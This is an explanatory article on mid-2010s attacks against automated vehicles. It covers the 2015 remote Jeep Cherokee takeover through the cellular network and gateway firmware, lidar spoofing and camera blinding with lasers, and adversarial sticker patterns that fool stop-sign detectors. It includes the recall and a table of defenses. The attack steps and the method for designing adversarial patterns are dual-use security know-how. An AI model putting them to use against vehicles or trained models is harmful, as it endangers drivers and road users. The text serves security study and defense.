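# Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles and Robots in the Mid-2010s and Their Influence on AI Security

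## How an automated vehicle can be attacked

In an automated vehicle, computers do some or all of the driving. The brakes and steering respond to electronic commands, so a person who can alter those commands, or the information they are based on, may be able to change how the vehicle moves. A cyber-physical attack manipulates a computer-controlled machine in a way that changes what it physically does. Drones, factory robots and surgical robots are open to the same kind of attack because they also turn electronic commands into movement.

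Such attacks became widely known in 2015, when two security researchers took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee. Within about two years, other groups had made a laser sensor report objects that were not there and had used stickers to make an image-recognition program misread a road sign. Only the sticker experiment attacked a trained AI model. The Jeep attack exploited a weakness in ordinary networked software, and the laser experiment exploited the way the sensor measures distance. Drawing lessons for AI security, the protection of AI systems against manipulation, requires distinguishing these cases, and the easiest way is to follow one piece of information through a vehicle.

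### From camera image to brake command

*Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues) divides the work of an automated vehicle into three phases: sense, understand and act. Cameras, radar and other instruments first collect raw data. Software then combines the data into a map of the surroundings that shows lane markings, pedestrians, signs and other vehicles. Finally, an "action engine" chooses whether to do nothing, warn the driver, assist or take control. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) makes nearly the same division, into sensing, perception and decision layers.

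Take a car that approaches a stop sign at 30 miles per hour. A camera behind the windshield records perhaps 20 frames a second, each of them a grid of pixel values. A detector, which is a trained model that finds objects in a scene and labels them, processes each frame and outputs a box around the sign with the label "stop sign". (A classifier has an easier job, since it only labels an image it is given and does not have to find the object first.)

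Detectors make mistakes in single frames, so a second program, the tracker, links detections over time. According to *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), the tracker usually opens a record for an object only after the detector has found it in a set number of consecutive frames, and deletes the record only after the object has been missing for another set number. In Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, those numbers are four and six. A planner uses the tracked sign to compute where the car should stop. A controller then converts the plan into brake commands, which travel over the car's internal network to the brakes.

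All of this has to happen early enough for the car to stop. A car moving at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 30 miles per hour (13.4 meters per second) and hard braking of 6 meters per second squared, that distance is 15 meters. A car that starts to brake any closer to the line will cross it, even if the camera records the sign clearly over the last few meters.

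Many automated vehicles also carry lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. The echo from an object 15 meters away returns after a tenth of a microsecond. Lidar detects the shape and position of objects, even in the dark, but Petit and colleagues expected vehicles to keep relying largely on cameras to recognize signs.

Some driving systems don't have these separate parts. Deng and colleagues describe "end-to-end" designs, in which a single model takes in camera images and outputs a steering angle. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks, excludes both these designs and driving systems built on foundation models (large general-purpose AI models). Most of what researchers know about how an error travels from sensor to brakes comes from vehicles with separate parts.

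### Three places of attack

As the vehicle approaches the stop sign, an attacker could target the brake command, the light that enters the camera, or the model that interprets the image.

**The software and network that carry commands.** A car contains many electronic control units (ECUs), small computers that each run one function, such as braking or steering assistance. *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, by Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, cites an estimate that a luxury car could have up to 70 of them. The units exchange messages over the CAN bus, a shared in-car network that the German supplier Bosch began to develop in 1983. Foster and Koscher (2015), in *Exploring Controller Area Networks*, explain that the bus is easy to abuse because every unit receives every message, any unit can send any message, and the receivers cannot verify the sender. The standard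 includes an error check, but it detects only accidental corruption, not forged messages.

Because the bus is open, an airbag controller can signal the engine controller to shut off the fuel pump after a crash, and the radio can adjust its volume to the car's speed. The same openness lets an attacker with access to the bus interfere with braking, even if the camera, detector and planner all work perfectly.

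To send commands over a car's internal network, the CAN bus, an attacker needs access to the bus and knowledge of the car's messages. Manufacturers generally keep the important messages secret, and the messages differ between models. Foster and Koscher note that the message that opens the trunk of one car may start the wipers of another. Researchers work out the messages by recording traffic on the bus while they operate the car. For access, Checkoway and colleagues list indirect physical access (an infected workshop laptop, or a music file that the owner plays), short-range wireless such as Bluetooth, and long-range wireless such as the car's cellular connection. All the points at which an attacker can send input make up the system's attack surface. The head unit, the car's radio, navigation and connectivity computer, is particularly exposed because it often connects to both the outside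 world and the CAN bus. Thieves use a cruder method, plugging a device directly into the bus to unlock and start a car. Newer in-car networks prevent this or make it harder, according to *Robust Multicast Origin Authentication in MACsec and CANsec for Automotive Scenarios* (2025).

An attacker can leave the car's software alone and manipulate the physical signal that reaches a sensor, either by blinding the sensor or by spoofing it. Blinding overwhelms a sensor so that it cannot register what is there. A camera lowers its exposure in bright light, but only down to a limit. If the light is still too bright at that limit, the image is overexposed and a stop sign can disappear from it. Spoofing sends a sensor a false signal that it processes as real. For instance, a lidar can register an attacker's well-timed laser pulse as an echo from an object and report an obstacle on an empty road.

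The attacker needs suitable equipment and a position from which to aim it. Petit and colleagues imagined a device in a car driving alongside, one on a guard rail, and a dishonest mechanic with a few minutes' access to the vehicle. Deng and colleagues add that the attacker must know something about the sensor hardware but does not need to know anything about the trained models that process its data.

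**The trained model that interprets the signal.** An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a trained model gives a wrong answer. For example, stickers on a stop sign can make the detector miss the sign or mislabel it, even though the camera records the altered sign accurately and nobody has tampered with the network. To find a pattern that works, the attacker typically starts with a candidate, measures how strongly the model still recognizes the sign, and adjusts the pattern to weaken that response. The attacker repeats this process over many simulated sign sizes and backgrounds before printing the result.

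Designing the pattern is much easier with a copy of the model. A white-box attack uses knowledge of the target's internal workings, and a black-box attack does not. In a black-box attack, the attacker may design the pattern on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the real one. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 53 papers on the security of AI in driving. Two-thirds of the attacks were white-box and only 9% were black-box; the rest assumed partial knowledge. An outsider would not normally have the model from a commercial car, so most of this research gave the attacker a considerable advantage.

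### Threat models

Security researchers use a threat model to state their assumptions about an attacker's identity, access, knowledge and goals. Checkoway and colleagues separate technical capabilities (what the attacker knows about the car and can build) from operational ones (what it takes to deliver the attack in the field). The US standards body NIST (2025) similarly classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

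Much of the early argument over car hacking was about threat models. In 2010, researchers at the universities behind the Checkoway paper showed that a person connected to a car's internal network could control its brakes. Critics replied that anyone with that access could simply cut the brake lines. Checkoway and colleagues accepted this criticism as justified, then showed that an attacker could gain access to the car's network from a distance.

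Most of the work since then assumes an outside attacker, a person or group that tries to manipulate the system without having any authority over it. Petit and colleagues chose this model because they thought it was the most realistic. The model does not cover an owner who tampers with the car, a dishonest employee of the manufacturer, or a driving system that goes wrong without an attacker.

### Fooling a part and changing what the car does

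An attack has component-level success if it fools one sensor or model, and system-level success if it changes what the complete vehicle does. The two can differ greatly, as Wang and colleagues found when they tested altered stop signs from earlier research. They printed the signs at full size, filmed them beside a real road at distances from 45 meters down to 4, and measured how often four detectors detected them. They then fed the detection rates into a driving simulator that included a tracker, a planner and brake control.

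The most effective attack hid the stop sign in 71% of frames, but none of the attacks made the simulated car run it in ten trials at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

The distances explain most of this. The 71% is an average over nine distance bands, and in the five farthest bands the same detector could not find an unaltered sign either. The attacks were weaker at closer range. Under one attack, a detector still found the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 meters, just before a car at 30 miles per hour has to brake. Apollo's tracker deletes an object after six missed frames in a row. If each frame independently has a 10% chance of a miss, the chance of six straight misses is one in a million.

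Altered signs can still be dangerous. Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to focus on the stretch of road where detection matters, and the share of runs with a violation rose by about 70 percentage points on average. Against the newest detector at 35 miles per hour, the share rose from zero to 100%. The results also depend on assumptions about the car. When the researchers simulated gentler braking, which has to begin farther from the sign, one of the original attacks caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of another driving program, Autoware.

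Only about a quarter of the work on attacks and defenses that Shen and colleagues reviewed tested the whole driving system. For camera-based object detection, the figure was 7%. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar gap for lidar. A false obstacle causes hard braking only if it appears close to the car, and spoofing an object within 5 meters of a modern sensor remains difficult. They consider a false moving vehicle at medium range more practical, because the car's software may predict that it will move into the car's path a moment later.

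Breaking into a machine already on the market proves that an attack worked on a real product, but a bench test of a sensor or an experiment on a classifier establishes only that one part can fail. Tests of commercial driving systems give a better indication of what would happen on the road. Only the record of real attacks shows what attackers do.

### Automation in cars on sale in 2015

The car in the stop-sign example brakes for the sign by itself. In 2015, only research vehicles did this, such as those in Google's self-driving program. Engineers grade automation on the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) scale, which runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). At level 1 the system controls either steering or speed. At level 2 it controls both, but a human has to watch the road and be ready to take over.

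Tesla's Autopilot, a level 2 system switched on in October 2015, was among the most advanced a buyer could get. It could steer, change lanes and manage speed. Mercedes-Benz had offered a similar system since 2013. Autopilot could not yet recognize the color of a traffic light, according to IndustryWeek's *Tesla Cars Can Now (Almost) Drive Themselves*. Tesla insisted that the driver remained responsible, as MIT Technology Review reported in *Drivers Push Tesla's Autopilot Beyond Its Abilities* (2015).

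Most cars had far less. They had what is commonly called driver assistance, functions such as automatic braking or parking that help a driver who remains responsible for the car. *Stopping power* (2015), a report from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), counted 212 of 784 models for sale in the United States with automatic braking, usually as an option. The institute's sister organization, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), estimated that less than 1% of registered vehicles had it in 2016. In September 2015, ten carmakers promised to make it standard, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. DOT and IIHS Announce Historic Commitment from 10 Automakers* (2015), but HLDI (2023) estimated that only 23% of registered vehicles had it even in 2022.

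Some of these systems used AI, in the form of trained classifiers, to pick out vehicles and pedestrians in camera images. But driver assistance was useful to an attacker on the CAN bus because it made steering and brakes respond to network messages. Valasek and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, point out that automatic parking and lane keeping required steering units to accept commands over the bus. The 2014 Jeep Cherokee had both features, along with a cruise control that could brake the car to a stop. An attacker could misuse these functions by forging the right messages, without having to fool a sensor or a trained model.

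## The 2015 remote takeover of a Jeep Cherokee

By 2015, researchers had shown on several cars that forged messages on the CAN bus could stop the engine or interfere with the brakes. Carmakers did not dispute this but said an attacker would have to get into the car first. Chris Valasek and Charlie Miller chose the Jeep to test that claim.

### The argument over physical access

In a 2010 paper, Karl Koscher and colleagues at the University of Washington and UC San Diego described connecting a computer to the internal network of a production sedan. They found that they could change the speedometer reading, kill the engine, and apply or release individual brakes regardless of what the driver did. In the UC San Diego Jacobs School of Engineering's announcement, *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), they advised owners not to be overly concerned and said they knew of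 no attackers who targeted cars.

A year later the same groups showed that an attacker could attack a car without plugging anything into it. Checkoway and colleagues worked on a moderately priced sedan with fewer than 30 control units. They altered a song file to play normally on a PC but send messages to the CAN bus when the car's CD player read it. They wrote a phone app that attacked the car over Bluetooth once the owner's phone connected. Without the owner's phone, they could guess the car's Bluetooth PIN at eight or nine tries a minute, which took 15 minutes, 12.5 hours and 13.5 hours in three trials. They also called the car's cellular modem and played a recording that contained the attack code. Each of these attacks gave them complete control of the car's computer systems.

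That might have ended the argument, but the researchers did not name the car or document the attacks in detail, so outsiders could not repeat them. (Valasek and Miller believe that the car in the 2010 study was a 2009 Chevrolet Malibu.)

Miller, then a security researcher at Twitter, and Valasek, of the security company IOActive, used a 2012 grant from DARPA, the US military's research agency, to attack a 2010 Ford Escape and a 2010 Toyota Prius. They published nearly everything, including their tools and the exact messages they had used. They considered remote entry already proven, so they plugged directly into the cars' networks. The industry replied that the attacks needed physical access. Toyota said its focus was on preventing hacking by wireless devices outside the vehicle, and added, "We believe our systems are robust and secure." The Prius experiment could not refute this, because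 nobody had attacked the Prius from outside.

So Valasek and Miller looked for a car they could attack remotely. In a survey published by IOActive (2014), they compared many models by how hard their designs made each of the three stages of a remote attack: getting in through an outside connection, sending messages to the control units that matter for safety, and making those units act. The 2014 Jeep Cherokee was one of three vehicles that combined many ways in, a simple internal network and many driver-assistance features. It also fit their budget. They note that their choice does not mean that other manufacturers' cars are safer.

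### From the cellular network to the head unit

The Jeep's head unit, a Harman Kardon system sold as Uconnect, connected to both of the car's CAN buses. One bus linked the engine, brakes and steering, and the other mostly linked comfort equipment such as the heated seats.

Valasek and Miller considered other ways into the car, such as the receivers for the key fob and the tire-pressure sensors. These receivers process very little data, which leaves little room for a programming mistake that an attacker could exploit. An attacker must also be nearby to use them, whereas the cellular connection works from anywhere with coverage.

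About a hundred programs on the head unit passed requests to one another through a shared messaging service. Normally only programs inside the same computer use such a service, but the Jeep's also accepted connections from the network and required no password. One of the programs behind it had a built-in function that ran any command it received with full administrator rights. Valasek and Miller had found a subtler flaw in the same program, but they didn't need it. FCA US (2015), the American arm of Fiat Chrysler, told the regulator in a chronology that the open port was unintentional and that the radio's firewall let outside devices communicate with it by default.

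The pair first reached the service through the car's Wi-Fi hotspot. This worked on an unaltered car, but only if the owner paid $34.99 a month for the hotspot and the attacker stayed within about 32 meters. (The hotspot's password was weaker than it looked, since the head unit derived it from the time on its clock.)

Next they bought a femtocell, a miniature cell tower that carriers supply to customers with bad reception at home. They assumed that Sprint, the Jeep's carrier, blocked traffic between its customers' devices, and that they would need their own tower to get around the block. In fact, any Sprint device in the country could connect to any other, and Valasek, in Pittsburgh, opened a connection to the service on the Jeep in St. Louis. The attacker had to be on Sprint's network, but a laptop connected through a Sprint phone was enough. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, also noted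 the network requirement in its alert, *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles (FCA) Uconnect Vulnerability* (2015).

An attacker who got this far could track the car's position, turn up the radio, change the fan speed, put a picture on the screen and disable the radio's knobs, none of which changed how the car drove.

### Across the gateway to the CAN bus

The processor that ran these programs could not send messages to the CAN bus. A second chip in the head unit did that, acting as a gateway between the entertainment software and the rest of the car. Valasek and Miller first tried to send messages through the channels that the head unit's own programs used. After a long time without success, they turned to the update mechanism.

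The main processor could replace the gateway's firmware (the software stored permanently on a chip), normally from a USB stick. The pair took the original firmware apart to learn how it worked, added code that forwarded any message they chose, and had the main processor install the altered version without a USB stick. The gateway accepted it because it never checked where firmware came from.

A carmaker can prevent this with code signing. Each update carries a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the chip refuses any update without a valid one. In *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, Miller (2019) doubts that the pair would have continued if the gateway had verified its code. In that case, they would have published a break-in to a car radio, with no effect on the steering or brakes. Researchers at Keen Security Lab in China got past the gateway of a Tesla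 Model S in the same way in 2016, and Tesla then added code signing.

### Steering and brakes

After altering the gateway, the pair could send any message to any control unit, but they still had to find out what the messages did. That work had taken them a year on the Ford and the Toyota. On the Jeep they worked out only a few messages, as examples.

The pair forged some of the messages that the car sends all the time in normal use, which let them lock and unlock the doors, switch on the turn signals and make the tachometer show a false engine speed. Certain messages also carried a counter and a checksum, a number computed from the rest of the message so that the receiver can detect corruption. A forged message needs the right checksum, so the pair reverse-engineered the firmware of the parking-assistance unit to find the rule for computing it. The same rule worked for every message they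 wanted to forge that had a one-byte checksum.

Parking and braking assistance mattered because they let messages control the car's steering and brakes. The Jeep's parking unit sent the power steering unit a message specifying the amount and direction of torque to apply to the steering wheel. A message from the collision prevention system similarly triggered the brakes. The pair had already steered one of their earlier cars at high speed using only the parking function.

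Forging messages was less effective on the Jeep than on the Prius. In both cars, the genuine units keep sending messages while the attacker sends forged ones. When the Prius's collision prevention system reported no need to brake and forged messages commanded braking, the brake unit followed whichever message arrived more often, so Valasek and Miller only had to send theirs faster. The Jeep's brake unit detected the conflict and switched off collision prevention entirely. This defeated the forged braking command, but it also meant that an attacker could disable a safety function by creating a conflict. Parking assistance shut down in the same way.

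The pair got around this by sending the parking unit the diagnostic messages that mechanics use to test a car's parts. These started a diagnostic session, during which the unit stopped sending its normal messages. The steering unit then received only forged instructions and turned the wheel. But most control units ignore diagnostic messages when the car is moving faster than 5 to 10 miles per hour, so the pair could fully control the steering only at low speed.

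Two other attacks had the same limit. One killed the engine by running a mechanic's test that shuts off a fuel injector. The other disabled the brakes by starting the procedure for bleeding them (letting air out of the brake lines).

A public notice that the FBI and the road-safety regulator issued in March 2016, the FBI's *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, sorts the results by speed:

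| Speed | What the researchers could manipulate |
|---|---|
| 5–10 miles per hour | Engine shutdown, disabling the brakes, steering |
| Any speed | Door locks, turn signals, tachometer, radio, heating and air conditioning, GPS |

A car without brakes at 10 miles per hour can still kill a pedestrian, but the attack fell far short of full control on a highway. The low-speed limit may not have stopped a determined attacker. Valasek and Miller write that they put minimal effort into this part because their subject was remote entry.

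Their 2016 paper on message injection suggests that the limit was largely a matter of effort. After further work on the messages, the pair could control steering and braking at speed, using a computer connected directly to the Jeep's network. The paper did not demonstrate a new way into that network. Miller's 2019 account covers the remote attack and the later work in consecutive sentences, so a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the pair had steered the Jeep at speed from a distance in 2015. However, because the altered gateway could send any message, an attacker who had known the 2016 methods before Sprint closed the cellular route might have used them remotely.

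### Estimating the number of vulnerable cars

Valasek and Miller also wanted to know how many cars had the same weakness. They scanned Sprint's network for vehicles that answered on the open port, without breaking into any of them. In one session they found 2,695 vehicles and identified 21 duplicates by vehicle identification number.

To turn these counts into a total, they used mark and recapture, a method for counting animals. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to an attempt in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord, in Denmark. Suppose that two searches of the same population find A and B items, and that R items turn up in both. If every item is equally easy to find, the share of the first search's finds that turns up again should match the share of the whole population N that the second search finds. That means R/A ≈ B/N,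 so

N ≈ AB/R.

Few repeats imply a large population. With 2,695 for both searches and 21 repeats, the formula gives about 346,000 vehicles.

The simple formula gives no indication of its own accuracy and can mislead when there are few repeats. Webster and Kemp therefore start by treating every possible value of N as equally likely and calculate how probable each value is in light of the searches. The average of that distribution is

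N = (A − 1)(B − 1)/(R − 2),

and its standard deviation is

σ = √[(A − 1)(B − 1)(A − R + 1)(B − R + 1) / ((R − 2)²(R − 3))].

For the Jeep scan, the first expression becomes 2,694 × 2,694 / 19, or about 382,000, and the second gives about 89,000. Valasek and Miller therefore put the number of vulnerable vehicles between 292,000 and 471,000. Their calculation uses 2,694 and 19, rather than the 2,695 and 21 in their text, because the formula subtracts one from the number of vehicles and two from the number of repeats.

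Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles, and the pair conceded that their estimate "was a bit low". The recall figure is more than eleven standard deviations above the estimate, so chance in the scan cannot explain the difference.

More likely, some cars were easier to find than others. The attack worked only on cars that were switched on, and presumably the scan did too. A delivery truck on the road all day has many chances to be found twice, while a car that stays in the garage is never found. Repeated detections of the busiest vehicles make the population look smaller than it is. The pair also knew of only two blocks of network addresses that Sprint used for vehicles, and thought there might be others.

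Fiat Chrysler's recall count covered the vehicles that had the affected radios, whether or not anyone could find them online. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017) lists 1,416,903 vehicles as "potentially involved". They included the 2015 Chrysler 300, Dodge Charger and Dodge Challenger, none of which had appeared in the scan.

On the other hand, the scan may have inflated the estimate, because the formula assumes two separate searches and Valasek and Miller describe a single session. If the 21 repeats came from one pool of 2,695 sightings, only about half as many pairs of sightings could have matched, and the same reasoning gives a total of about 173,000. Valasek and Miller acknowledge that their setup did not exactly meet the model's assumptions. The scan is good evidence that the weakness affected at least the 2,600 or so vehicles that answered, but the estimate of 382,000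 deserves little weight.

The attack required no action by the driver, and a hacked car could scan for other cars. Valasek and Miller warned that someone could therefore write a worm, a program that spreads from car to car, though they did not write one themselves.

### Disclosure and recall

Fiat Chrysler knew of a problem before Valasek and Miller reported it. According to FCA US's chronology, an outside firm identified the vulnerability in January 2014 during a penetration test, an authorized attempt to break in. Valasek and Miller told the company about the exposed service in October 2014. In March 2015 they reported that they could reprogram the gateway and said they planned to present their findings at the Black Hat and DEF CON security conferences in August. In May they reported that the cellular route also worked. Fiat Chrysler released a software update on July 16, 2015.

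Nine months is a long time to leave such a weakness open. In the company's defense, the pair's reports before May described an attack over Wi-Fi, which a criminal would have had to carry out from close by, one car at a time. But the company had known of the vulnerability since January 2014 and could have checked whether it was also reachable over the cellular connection.

*Wired* published its account on July 21. Its reporter, Andy Greenberg, drove the Jeep on a highway in St. Louis while Miller and Valasek sent commands from Miller's home. They took over the air conditioning, radio and windshield wipers, and disabled the transmission. According to the summary of the article in the CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015), Greenberg had to stop and restart the car to restore normal operation. The FBI's list does not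 include the transmission, but losing it was probably the most dangerous effect anyone demonstrated in 2015, because the car was in highway traffic.

Critics objected to the demonstration because a car that loses power on a highway endangers the people behind it as well as its driver, and the other motorists had not agreed to take part in an experiment. The criticism seems fair. The two researchers could have shown the same thing on a closed track, though probably with less publicity.

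The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had received the pair's report on July 20, before the article. After the article, Fiat Chrysler submitted its recall report on July 23 and announced the recall of about 1.4 million vehicles on July 24. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall the same day. Sprint blocked the port that the attack used, on July 23 according to FCA US's *Statement* (2015) and on July 24 according to Valasek and Miller.

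After the block, attackers could reach the car only from close range, over its Wi-Fi or through a femtocell. The software update addressed the vulnerability in the car itself. Valasek and Miller scanned a head unit over Wi-Fi and found eight open ports before the update and none after it.

Fiat Chrysler still maintained in the recall report it filed with the regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2015), that exploiting the flaw had required "physical access to a subject vehicle". The pair had needed physical access for their research, which involved months of taking apart a Jeep that Miller owned, but the resulting attack worked on a car that the attacker had never touched.

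According to the FBI notice, NHTSA regarded the flaw as an unreasonable risk to safety for three reasons. An attacker could manipulate critical control systems, a huge number of vehicles were at risk, and exploitation was likely because the researchers were about to publish most of their work. The recall was still necessary after Sprint's block, according to the notice, because short-range weaknesses remained.

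Owners could download the update to a USB drive, have a dealer install it, or wait for Fiat Chrysler to mail them a drive. The FBI warned that criminals might mail out drives with malicious software. It also told owners to be careful about the devices that insurers and others supply for the diagnostic port, because these can give a car a wireless connection it did not have before.

Fiat Chrysler had fixed about 75% of the recalled vehicles by the April 2016 report. By July 2017, it had fixed 1,397,612 of 1,416,832, or nearly 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017).

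Fiat Chrysler said it knew of no unauthorized remote hack of any of its vehicles in the real world. That may well be true, but the company had few ways to find out. Miller recalls that the pair attacked the Jeep hundreds of times and reprogrammed its control units tens of times, and that the car never reported a problem to Chrysler or took significant defensive action. The attack also left almost no forensic evidence. NHTSA's *ODI Resume*, the regulator's summary of its inquiry, records 30 complaints or field reports alleging thefts from vehicles or odd behavior that owners connected with the flaw, none of them confirmed as attacks.

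### An attack without AI

No step in the attack involved a trained model. The Jeep had a forward-facing camera, which its lane-keeping function used to track the painted lines on the road, but Valasek and Miller had no reason to show the camera a misleading picture.

Both the weaknesses and the remedies were familiar from ordinary computer security. Years before regulators made rules on vehicle cybersecurity, the CERT Coordination Center advised manufacturers to plan for skilled, well-funded attackers and to isolate safety-critical systems from entertainment and remote communications. Miller argues that securing cars requires no fundamentally new ideas, only careful use of methods that companies already apply to their office networks, such as closing unneeded connections, verifying code, separating networks and watching for unusual activity.

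This conclusion does not apply to trained models, although writers on AI security often cite the Jeep. Code signing can prove that a car's software is the version the manufacturer approved, but an approved image classifier can still misread a stop sign with stickers on it.

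## Laboratory attacks on lidar and cameras

At Black Hat Europe in 2015, Petit and colleagues presented attacks that work by shining light into a vehicle's sensors. They tested the attacks on a laboratory bench against two commercial products, the ibeo LUX 3 lidar and the MobilEye C2-270 camera. Code signing offers no protection against these attacks because they don't alter the software.

Petit and colleagues thought the most realistic attacker was an outsider, who they assumed had little time or money and did not know how the sensors worked internally. This attacker can't take apart every sensor on the market, so they need tricks that work on many of them. The team chose lidar and cameras partly for practical reasons. Attacking radar or satellite navigation in the Netherlands would have required a radio license, but they could shine light at a lidar and a camera in a room, without a car.

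The team put the cost of its hardware below $60, including 65 cents for the light detector and $43.25 for the laser. That figure evidently excludes the laboratory instruments, since the main lidar experiment also used an oscilloscope and two pulse generators.

### Timing a false echo

If an echo returns to the lidar after a time Δt, the light has covered the distance to the object twice, so that distance is

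l = cΔt/2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300 million meters per second. The LUX 3 has a range of up to 200 meters. Light needs 1.33 microseconds to travel that far and back, so the lidar has to listen for at least that long after each pulse. An attacker's pulse has to arrive within this window, since a later one has no effect.

The team first tried relaying the signal. A light detector picked up the lidar's pulses and triggered a laser that sent copies back. The only real object ahead was a wall one meter away, but the lidar also reported objects at 20 and 50 meters. Nothing in a pulse identified the lidar that had sent it, so the lidar could not distinguish the copies from real echoes.

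The team delayed the copies to control where the false objects appeared. An extra delay d moves a false point cd/2 farther away, or 15 meters for every 100 nanoseconds. The team used such delays to produce copies of the wall at 40, 50 and 70 meters.

The lidar's software classified the false walls as large unknown objects, and sometimes as cars, but it had trouble tracking them. In less than half a second, it registered one false wall as three new objects in succession. A driving system might ignore such an object if it waits for several consecutive detections, or brake if it reacts to anything large. Petit and colleagues could not test this because they had no complete driving system. They also pointed out that the lidar could track only 65 objects at once, so many false objects might keep it from tracking real ones.

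The nearest false object appeared at 20 meters in the relay experiment and at about 40 meters in the later experiment. The researchers attributed the 20-meter limit to a 64-nanosecond delay in their cables and circuits, which they equated with 20 meters. Light travels about 19.2 meters in 64 nanoseconds, but lidar halves that distance to account for the round trip, so the delay would add only about 9.6 meters. The researchers seem to have forgotten to divide by two. Moving an echo from 1 meter to 20 would take about 127 nanoseconds. The error doesn't affect the positions of the false walls, which come from the lidar's output, but the delay explains only part of the 20-meter limit.

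That limit makes the attack less dangerous. A car traveling at 30 miles per hour can stop for a false wall 40 meters ahead by braking at 2.2 meters per second squared, which is gentle. If the wall appeared 5 meters ahead, the car would have to brake at 18 meters per second squared, more than ordinary tires allow. At highway speed, even 40 meters would be too little room to stop.

### Blinding a camera

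The MobilEye C2-270 is a driver-assistance camera that sits behind the windshield and warns the driver of dangers such as an imminent collision. Its exposure adjusts in small steps, so a sudden bright light can spoil the image until it finishes adjusting. The team aimed five kinds of light at the camera from 50 centimeters to 2 meters away, most of them in both a dark room and a lit one. They compared the brightness of each video frame with that of the first to measure how long the disturbance lasted.

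| Light source | Blinding time |
|---|---|
| Ultraviolet LED | 0.6–1.0 seconds in three of eight trials, none recorded in the others |
| White LED | 0.4–1.7 seconds |
| Infrared LED (850 nanometers) | 1.7–5.5 seconds in seven of eight trials, none recorded in the other |
| Infrared LED array (940 nanometers) | 1.3–6.0 seconds |
| Red laser | No recovery |

These times cover more than the camera's recovery. In the one trial the team describes in detail, the infrared array was on for five seconds and the camera recovered 0.3 seconds after it went off, so most of the resulting 5.3 seconds is the time the researchers left the light on. They recorded an infinite time for the laser because the camera never adapted to the beam. They probably did not mean that the laser had destroyed the camera, since elsewhere they call its effect temporary.

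To test whether blinding affected the warnings, the researchers played dashboard video on a tablet in front of the camera and simulated a speed of 130 kilometers per hour. The device normally detected the car ahead, but its display stayed blank when the laser was on.

Aiming the laser would be harder on the road. Its beam was about 1.5 millimeters wide and the camera's lens about 5, so a person could hardly keep the beam on the lens between two moving cars. If such a narrow beam hit one camera, a second with an overlapping view would still work, although a wider beam might hit both. A filter could block the invisible light from infrared LEDs, but only by day, since the camera uses infrared light at night, and it would not stop a red laser. A lens coating that darkens in strong light could in principle block both the LEDs and the laser, but the team did not test one.

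All these experiments took place indoors, and nobody attacked a moving vehicle. The team expected similar results outdoors but did not measure the range of the lidar attacks. The team estimated that the lidar's pulses would be about 1.5 meters apart at a distance of 100 meters, so a detector 5 millimeters wide would usually miss them.

The following year, Yan, Xu and Liu (2016) tested sensors on a Tesla for *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles*. They found weaknesses in radar and in ultrasonic sensors, which measure short distances with sound, so the problem extended beyond sensors that use light.

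### False points closer than the attacker

A relayed pulse always makes an object appear farther away than the attacker's equipment, so an attacker driving just ahead of the target would be a more urgent obstacle than the false one. The 2017 paper *Illusion and Dazzle*, by Shin, Kim and colleagues, showed how to overcome this limit on another lidar, the Velodyne VLP-16.

An attacker 12 meters from the lidar who wants a false point to appear at 2 meters needs a delay of 2 × (2 − 12)/c, or about −67 nanoseconds, so the attacker's laser must fire before the lidar's pulse arrives. The attacker cannot react to a pulse that has yet to arrive, but the VLP-16 repeated its firing pattern about every 55 microseconds, so the attacker could detect one pulse and fire just before the corresponding pulse in the next cycle. Shin and colleagues used this method to place false points between the lidar and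 their own equipment 12 meters away.

Shin and colleagues could produce at most ten false points, in a row about 2 degrees wide. At 55 meters, the row would be 1.9 meters wide, about the width of a car. British government figures give 55 meters as the braking distance at 60 miles per hour. Shin and colleagues argued that a vehicle would therefore have to brake immediately, without time to check whether the points were real. They assumed that the vehicle's software would treat ten points as an obstacle, but did not test this.

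The width of the row came from a weakness in the lidar's design. A lidar that turns 20 times a second rotates only 0.0048 degrees in the 667 nanoseconds that light takes to travel 100 meters and back. In principle, its receiver could ignore light from any wider angle, but the VLP-16 accepted light from an angle about 400 times as wide.

Shin and colleagues also blinded the lidar. A weak infrared laser filled part of its view with random points, and a strong one left a sector empty, so that a metal plate in front of the lidar disappeared from the data. When the strong light hit the curved glass cover at an angle, false points appeared away from the attacker's direction, probably because the glass bent or reflected the light. An attacker in the next lane might use this effect to put false points in the target's path.

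Both groups proposed defenses, and nearly all of them have a cost:

| Proposed defense | Attack it answers | Cost or remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the time between pulses | False points that depend on predicting the next pulse | Does not prevent blinding |
| Skip some pulses at random but keep listening | Spoofing, since an echo without a pulse reveals the attacker | A few missing measurements |
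| Give each pulse a random shape | False points closer than the attacker | Relayed copies can still appear farther away |
| Measure each direction several times | Randomly timed false pulses | Four measurements cut 50 scans a second to 12.5 |
| Shorten the listening window | False echoes that arrive late | Half the window means half the range |
| Narrow the receiving angle | Wide blinded sectors and wide false objects | Lower sensitivity |
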